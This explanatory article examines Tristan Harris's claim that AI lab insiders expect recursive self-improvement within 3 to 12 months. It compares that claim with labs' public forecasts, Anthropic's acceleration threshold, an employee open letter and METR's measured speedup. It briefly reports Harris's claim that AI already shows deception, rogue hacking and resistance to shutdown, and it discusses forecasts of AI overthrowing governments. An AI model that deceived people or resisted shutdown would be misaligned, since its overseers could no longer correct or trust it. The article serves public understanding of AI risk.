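# Tristan Harris's Claim That AI Lab Insiders Expect Recursive Self-Improvement Within 12 Months

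## What Harris said and what the terms mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor, which then does the same, without needing human researchers. No AI system does this yet. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by mathematicians, philosophers and novelists, but in 2026 the general press began covering it as a story about real companies. In August, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reported in *TIME* that the people building AI fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. On 25 November, the technology critic Tristan Harris said on *Big Technology Podcast* that people at the AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, believe RSI could be 3 to 12 months away.

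Harris spent three years as a design ethicist at Google, working out how technology should "ethically" steer what people think and do in front of screens, according to a Milken Institute biography. He is now co-founder and president of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, and many people know him from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. A second film featuring Harris, *The AI Doc*, reached theaters in March 2026, according to the show notes for The Great Simplification's *Ep 214*. He discussed it with its director, Daniel Roher, in October on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

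Harris's contacts matter more to his claim about the labs than his films do. He is not an insider in the sense of working for a company that builds the most capable AI models, but he said on the podcast Talk Easy that people inside some of the labs had called him. He compared their calls to one from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb.

Harris's host in November was Alex Kantrowitz, a Silicon Valley journalist whose past guests include Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison, according to his show, *Big Technology Podcast*. Kantrowitz had already discussed AI self-improvement with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in April 2026, according to the show's episode list.

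### The exchange

The wording of the exchange comes from an article by the markets and politics website ZeroHedge. ChinaTechNews.com reposted the article on 29 November as *Listen* (2026). The account is second-hand, and ZeroHedge's writers chose which sentences to quote and filled the gaps in their own words.

Near the end of the conversation, Kantrowitz brought up recursive self-improvement (RSI), which ZeroHedge describes as the point where AI takes over its own development and humans are no longer involved. He said Harris talks to the labs' safety people "probably more than anybody" and asked how close that point was. Harris answered, "I think that people at the labs believe this could happen," and gave a range of 3 to 12 months. Kantrowitz asked, "Seriously believe this?" Harris replied, "Seriously believe this," and added that he knew people would be afraid when they heard it.

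Harris then asked for a red line now, before AI development runs by itself. He said nobody knows what comes out of a process in which AI automates AI development in "some kind of infinite closed loop," and he compared the moment to the scene in *Oppenheimer* where physicists calculate the odds of setting the atmosphere on fire. He also said that AI already shows the "sci fi behaviors" that end badly in films, and named deception, swarms, rogue hacking and resistance to shutdown. The closed-loop remark helps to clarify the forecast. The definition of RSI in *Listen* is a paraphrase, but this remark describes the same process, one with no people in it, in Harris's own words.

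Harris reported what other people believe, qualified it with "I think", and gave no date of his own. His own views are not hard to guess. A year earlier, the billing for his interview on *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed by Singju Post, 2025) included the prospect of "runaway" AI research by 2027. But his answer to Kantrowitz could be accurate even if he thought the insiders were wrong. It would be inaccurate if insiders gave later dates when asked directly, so checking it requires finding out what they say.

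"People at the labs" is vague too. It could mean most of the staff or a few friends. Kantrowitz's introduction points to safety researchers in particular, whose job is to think about what might go wrong, and their opinions may differ from those of the labs' engineers. The range "3 to 12 months" is also ambiguous, since it could span the shortest and longest estimates Harris has heard from different people, or it could reflect one person's uncertainty.

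The word "could" in Harris's remark leaves open how likely the insiders think RSI is. Someone who gives RSI a one in ten chance of arriving by next autumn sincerely believes that it could happen by then. Kantrowitz's follow-up established that the insiders are sincere, in Harris's judgment, but not what probability they have in mind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a conversation with the researcher Ege Erdil, who gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A reporter could truthfully write that Erdil believes an intelligence explosion could happen within about two years, but this would mislead readers about what Erdil expects. Similarly, anyone who retells Harris's remark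 as "insiders expect RSI within a year" claims more than he did.

### When the window opens and closes

Harris was counting from October 2026. ZeroHedge places the recording in the month before the episode's release and reports that Harris had just returned from Iceland, where he attended a screening of *The AI Doc* for the 40th anniversary of the 1986 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The summit took place in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, so Harris and Kantrowitz probably spoke in the second half of the month. Three to twelve months from then is January to October 2027. Counting from the release would give late February to late November, which is more than a month too late.

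The October date also limits what Harris can have been reacting to. By then Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published its figures on how much of its research Claude was doing, and OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern." In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and reviews AI companies' risk claims, published an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. The hosts of Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down* discussed it in mid-November as that week's news, along with a story in *The Verge* about researchers' alarm at it. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that month. None of this was public when Harris spoke, though listeners who heard the episode in late November, with the METR assessment fresh in mind, could mistake the forecast for a response to it. Insiders may well have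 seen some of the November material early, since they use their companies' models before anyone else does.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind RSI goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

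Part of this is close to true by definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. The explosion also requires the improvements to come faster and faster instead of petering out. Suppose that the first AI-built successor takes 12 months, that each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and that each brings a similar gain. The intervals are then 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. (In general, if the first interval is *T* and each interval is *r* times the one before, the total approaches *T*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.) In reality some physical limit would end the series, but the machines could improve a great deal before then.

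Now suppose that every generation takes 12 months, because the chips need that long to train a model no matter who designed it. AI then improves itself without human help, but at a steady pace. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, each generation takes longer than the last. All three cases count as RSI, but only the one in which the intervals shrink leads to the explosion Good described.

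Good's machine had to outdo people at everything. The version the labs discuss requires less, because an AI that is very good at AI research but mediocre at running a hospital could still build its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor." The company says that it has not reached that point and that RSI is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

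Some leading companies use "RSI" for any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the job fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. A forecast of RSI in that loose sense would describe something that is already happening. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the strict sense as AI that designs the next version of itself, which then designs the version after that.

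### From assistant to explosion

People who talk about AI "doing AI research" tend to treat several different situations as the same, and these fall between what Thickstun describes and what Good describes.

In the mildest sense, AI is an assistant: people decide what to work on, and AI does pieces of the work. Those pieces have grown. According to Anthropic's timeline, staff first copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors, then used agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In September 2026 the company said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. This still counts as assistance, because "leading", as defined in ABC News's report, means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI's "research intern" is similar, a system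 that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A much bigger change would be AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that a lab gets two years of past progress in one. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at some stated earlier rate. It is easy to confuse with labor uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Labor uplift is usually much larger, because researchers spend a lot of time waiting. In a 100-day project, for example, researchers might spend half the time writing and fixing code and half waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. AI that makes the coding four times as fast cuts the first half to 12.5 days but doesn't shorten the second. The project now takes 62.5 days, so it goes 1.6 times as fast, not 4. Even if the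 coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so it could go at most twice as fast. A lab could therefore have far more productive programmers and still fall short of doubling its pace, unless it also found more computing power for experiments or wasted less of it on bad ones.

Research taste, the skill of knowing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, is a large part of what separates AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. In a demonstration from April 2026, the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment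 and shared their findings with one another, but humans had picked the problem and written the rubric for scoring the answers. To replace the researchers, AI would also have to pick the problems and write the rubrics, and do all of this work as well as the best people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls AI at that level the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its practical test is whether a company would rather keep only the AI than keep its best human researchers without AI.

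Taking humans out of the loop requires a decision as well as the ability to do it. A company whose AI could do all the research might still have people set the goals, read the safety tests and approve each training run. OpenAI wrote in September that rapid RSI is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue," and that whether to go ahead must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. A lab could also hand the whole process to its present models tomorrow, though they would probably build a worse successor than its staff would. The "could" in Harris's answer is therefore ambiguous in a second way. The insiders may have meant that their companies will soon be able to close the loop, or that they will soon close it.

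An intelligence explosion might follow. Aguirre expects AI research to speed up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Whether that is enough for an explosion depends on the intervals in Good's series, which are only partly determined by AI's working speed. Anthropic's list of possible limits on progress includes how fast the world can make chips, expand electricity grids and move data between processors. The company thinks a stall is unlikely, but if each round of improvement had to wait for new power stations, progress would be slow at first, however capable the AI was.

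The forecast "AI will be doing AI research by October 2027" can mean several things. If it means that AI assists researchers, it is out of date, because AI already does a good deal of that work. If it means that AI doubles the pace of research, it is a serious claim about the industry, but people remain in charge of the research. If it means that AI replaces the researchers, some of the most sought-after technical staff in the world will have nothing left to add to their companies' central work within a year. If it means an intelligence explosion, it becomes a forecast about who governs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a forecast of that kind from Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Even writers who follow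 the subject closely group these events together. In one sentence, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists superintelligent AI researchers, AI that can do all remote work and AI that can overthrow governments as things that might arrive within a year, then immediately adds that they might not.

Taken with the question he was answering, Harris's answer is about the loop with no humans in it, which is well towards the extreme end of what the term can mean. The insiders weren't answering that question and may have meant something weaker. If an engineer told Harris over dinner that "the models will be doing our jobs by summer," for example, the engineer may have meant that AI would replace the researchers, or only that nobody on the team would still be writing code.

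## What people at the AI labs say on the record

Harris named none of the people he was describing, so the best check on his claim is what lab leaders and staff say under their own names. A statement fully supports him if it predicts that AI will build its own successor without people, and that this will happen between January and October 2027. Few statements meet both conditions. Several insiders give later dates, and some of the earliest dates are for easier milestones.

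### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the forecast closest to Harris's. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation autonomously builds the next. That range, January 2027 to January 2028, starts in the same month as Harris's window and ends three months after Harris's does. Both men describe the same event as something that may happen.

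Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more cautious. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If the total is exactly 60% and the risk is the same in each of the 32 months, the monthly chance is about 2.8%, and the chance over the 12 months from October 2026 is about 29%. The 29% would be lower if the monthly chance rises as models improve, because more of the 60% would then fall in later months. Someone with Clark's views could sincerely tell a friend that it could happen within a year while thinking it probably won't.

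Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic issued on 4 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper gives no date for RSI. Its timeline of how the company works ends with a stage called "Closing the loop," marked "20XX?". Clark and co-author Marina Favaro sketched three futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might do most of the development work while people kept choosing research directions and judging the results. Or AI might build its successors by itself. They wrote that the evidence pointed to the second, though they called full RSI plausible if the trends continue and AI acquires the ingenuity of the best human researchers. For 2027, they made the more modest claim that AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

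The paper also includes a survey of lab staff, which asked about productivity rather than dates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model that spring, as with no AI at all. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By November some staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). These estimates help explain why people inside the company might feel that the end of human research is near, but they describe how much more people produce with AI while still doing the work themselves.

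### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's most formal statement, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, concerns a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI has automated research.

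For progress to count as dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much to the research. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to produce more acceleration if it continues.

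Progress compounds, so doubling its rate requires more than doubling a year's growth. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms get three times as much out of it, so "effective" computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective computing power must grow 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 18.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the company twice changed its account of where it stood. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time. Commentators picked up the phrase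 "may imminently meet", but eight days later, on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold." It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The rules allow this because they cover an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Zinner thinks they should, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR, which saw the unredacted figures,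 considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the figures, read METR's public report as evidence that the company had already crossed it.

None of this means that Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the acceleration threshold. On 9 November, the day before the final version of the prospectus, it released a safety assessment of a newer and stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zinner, the company judged that this model did not seem close to replacing the research staff and had not met the acceleration threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Replacement is the part of the threshold that resembles what Harris described, because a lab can double its pace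 while keeping all of its researchers.

Harris recorded his interview before any of the November wording was public. An Anthropic employee who expected the determination could have told him something startling about the next few months without having RSI in mind.

The 2 November version of the prospectus also covers whether Anthropic would close the loop if it could. According to a summary by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, Anthropic has no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically feasible. The company is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that "closing the loop" was the core business plan and that Anthropic expected to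 lose to its rivals without it. The two accounts are compatible if the company wants a loop that people still oversee and understand. Such a loop would enormously change how companies build AI, but Kantrowitz asked about a process with no humans in it.

Anthropic's official publications don't give a date for recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that when the company announced in September that Claude was leading about a quarter of its model research, it did not say how close it was to fully autonomous improvement. The dates come from personal statements by Amodei and Clark.

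### OpenAI's two dated goals

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built its AI "intern" on time. OpenAI set this goal, defined the term and judged the result, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. It still suggests that the company is roughly on its published schedule.

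OpenAI's March 2028 target is 17 months after the interview and five months after Harris's window closes. An automated researcher would also fall short of RSI if people still chose its projects and decided when to train the next model. OpenAI's staff may privately expect to beat the target, which is not a forecast. But any of them who told Harris 3 to 12 months would be expecting the company to build the researcher and go on to reach RSI 5 to 14 months before the date set for the researcher alone. Delivering the intern on time doesn't suggest that OpenAI is a year ahead of schedule.

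Altman's more recent remarks are about the pace of development and contain no dates. On 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI and White House officials had discussed the "need" to pace AI as models become more capable (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to naming a time limit. In a September blog post titled *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." The quotation comes from Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which describes a debate inside OpenAI over how fast it is safe to go. Pachocki was judging how long the industry can safely continue at full speed. He could believe this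 even if he thought recursive self-improvement was five years off, as long as he considered models well short of it dangerous enough.

### Google DeepMind and AGI

The best-known forecasts from Google DeepMind are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. On 25 November, co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg.

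Hassabis and Legg differ partly because they define AGI differently. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to make discoveries like Einstein's. Legg's minimal version is AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

None of these is RSI. Most people can't design a frontier AI model, so an AI that matched a typical person at everything could qualify as minimal AGI and still be unable to build its successor. Legg's 65% is therefore not a 65% chance of what Harris described, even though the end of 2027 is only about two months after Harris's window closes. Hassabis's standard may be harder to meet than RSI, since an AI could take over the work of an AI lab while remaining poor at much else. If that AI then built AGI, RSI would come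 first, possibly by a year or more. Hassabis's forecast is therefore compatible with RSI in 2027, but he could just as well expect human researchers to build AGI themselves.

### Three researchers on why growth isn't explosive yet

Employees of the largest labs often cannot discuss their work freely. For the September 2026 podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) chose three researchers from somewhat more open companies because they could speak on the record. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten. None of these companies builds the most capable models, so the three are better described as close observers of the frontier than as insiders.

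Patel asked them to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason. Their answers are easy to misquote as forecasts because they were explaining an outcome he had stipulated. Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at anything people turn into a test while a gap remained between tests and reality, but called this unlikely. O'Neill said the answer depended on how far today's methods are from the best learning system that could run on a chip.

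Schulman agreed with Millidge and added that capabilities are not currently growing explosively because research and engineering still get held up wherever the models are weak, especially where they have poor judgment or can't check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make its user 100 times as productive. Schulman also described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who decide that it is AGI, and then starts to seem dumb after a month or so of use. He found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen. The pattern is a reason for caution about forecasts made in the first weeks after a release, though few cycles may remain.

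### "Pacing the Frontier"

The nearest thing to a collective statement by insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." They say the effect on AI progress is hard to predict, but that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need a way to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

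Their one request is for Washington to back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

The sentence about being close to automating AI research is the most important for Harris's claim, because it shows that a large group of insiders, including some of the most senior, would publicly endorse the idea that this could be near. But "close" does not specify a timeframe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, criticized the letter as far too mild but called this passage solid, apart from a few "weasel-words."

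*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatures from the first day. It has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, so Harris's figure of 1,300 is right. The signers are a small share of the companies' staff. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated on the first evening that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff, who have no special knowledge of when AI will automate research.

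The senior names matter more than the percentages. Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed the letter, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Schulman also signed, along with Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI helped shape its wording. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future."

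Harris has summarized the letter as 1,300 employees who "want to slow down," which goes further than the text. As Mowshowitz points out, the signers ask for preparations, not a change of pace now. The Decoder likewise reported that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary." Harris's shorthand is common. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* uses it in the headline but describes the letter more carefully in the article.

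Some of the signers want what Harris says they want. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Others disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace is not yet dangerous. Vie McCoy of OpenAI does not favor stopping, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. An accurate summary would be that 1,300 employees want the world to be able to slow down.

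A few signers gave timeframes in their comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that many researchers consider RSI plausible "within the next few years." Wolfe and Song, like Harris, were reporting other people's opinions. Hadfield thought AI's acceleration of research could make the pace dangerous over the next couple of years. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety testing at Meta, expects superhuman AI "very soon," by which he means within 3 to 10 years. Insiders who say "soon" or "close" without giving a figure therefore may not mean months.

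### How the public dates compare with 3 to 12 months

Harris's window runs from January to October 2027.

| Who | When | Milestone | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds the next generation | Perhaps 1 to 2 years (January 2027 to January 2028) |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI fully trains its successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
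| Dawn Song, Meta | July 2026 | RSI | Plausible within a few years, according to many researchers |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | July 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Plausible within 2 years, according to many experts |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | AI progress at double speed | Threshold met, on the basis of expectations |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
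| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years |
| Michael Tontchev, Meta | July 2026 | Superhuman AI | 3 to 10 years |

Only Amodei's forecast matches Harris's claim on both the event and the date, and even his range runs past October 2027. He is an important exception because he runs one of the companies that could achieve recursive self-improvement.

Clark, Song and Wolfe are talking about longer periods. Their statements don't rule out 2027, since "by the end of 2028" includes it, but they don't single it out. OpenAI's goal for its automated researcher falls after the 12-month window, and reaching it would not by itself take people out of the process. The other entries in the table concern different milestones. Anthropic's determination is the most likely to mislead, because it is recent, official and alarming, and a headline about AI "dramatically accelerating"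 AI research sounds like RSI to readers who haven't seen the definition.

Kantrowitz asked about the labs' safety staff, and those who commented on the letter were worried but mostly vague about timing. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to keep up with new risks and will "at some point" hit problems that need more time. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, "in the near future." Harris could have had either of them in mind, but neither mentioned 3 to 12 months in these comments.

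## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Predictions of when RSI will happen are opinions, but the current pace of AI research can be roughly measured. The most thorough attempt by an outsider is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was now the main reason. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence for this out of the public version.

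### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

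*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore worked from the company's records and what its staff said about them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on that.

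Outsiders usually track AI progress by launch dates, but a lab's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and some models are never released. METR did not try the unreleased models, but it saw their scores and could place them on the timeline by the day they became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out.

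Most of the team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. (Cotra says the comparison was with the previous twelve months, but Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all give the longer period.) METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

A task is "well-specified" if it is clear and someone can grade the result. News reports tend to omit this qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR was estimating how much better the models get at a particular kind of task in a year, but a reader could take the story to mean that the company releases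 new models twice as often.

### How benchmark scores become an acceleration figure

The main public evidence for the doubling is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to deal with a common problem. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch's method combines many benchmarks by estimating two things at once from a large table of scores: how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. In its basic form, the relation is

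expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 73%, one 20 points above should get 88% and one 40 points above should get 98%. The method can even compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

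METR could then plot each model's single score against its date. The slope of a line through this plot is the number of points gained per year, and the acceleration is the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year (29 ÷ 1.9).

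This arithmetic works only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nobody can check that directly, because capability has no natural unit.

### How much the figure depends on the method

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

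Much of that range comes from an assumption about how difficulty is spread among tasks. If most of a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, but the same rise in score takes a much larger improvement if the tasks range evenly from easy to very hard. The assumption therefore stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well.

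Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (its models get most of the questions right). In the example above, a model that improves from 20 to 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty gains only 10 percentage points in its score, so a few questions with wrong answer keys could change the capability estimate a lot.

METR estimated 1.4 rather than 1.9 when it included models from all developers, and it offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. High scores from heavily tuned models would make hard benchmarks look easier than they are, so Anthropic's recent models would get too little credit for passing them, and 1.9 would be the better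 figure. A lab moving at 1.4 times its old pace is well short of the doubling in Anthropic's own policy.

If a lab builds one unusually large model, its scores jump and then rise at the old rate from a higher starting point. A straight line drawn through the jump looks steeper, although the lab's rate of progress hasn't changed. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for both and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. These are one commenter's fits to a small number of points,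 but they show that allowing for a jump can still leave a substantial acceleration.

The estimate had been rising before METR published. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's safety documentation put the speedup at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 for a Haiku model. The estimate rose to 1.9 with the most recent internal models.

### What caused the acceleration

METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster pace of progress. Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, which makes them better, but it was doing so before October 2025 too. If compute triples every year, it contributes a steady amount of progress each year, so it would have to grow faster than before to explain a faster pace.

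dprkay points out that the statement may be narrower than it sounds. It could mean only that compute doesn't explain the steeper slope, which would leave room for a one-time jump from Mythos being a bigger model. It also leaves the other inputs to research alone. Of eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, two brought up hiring, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor.

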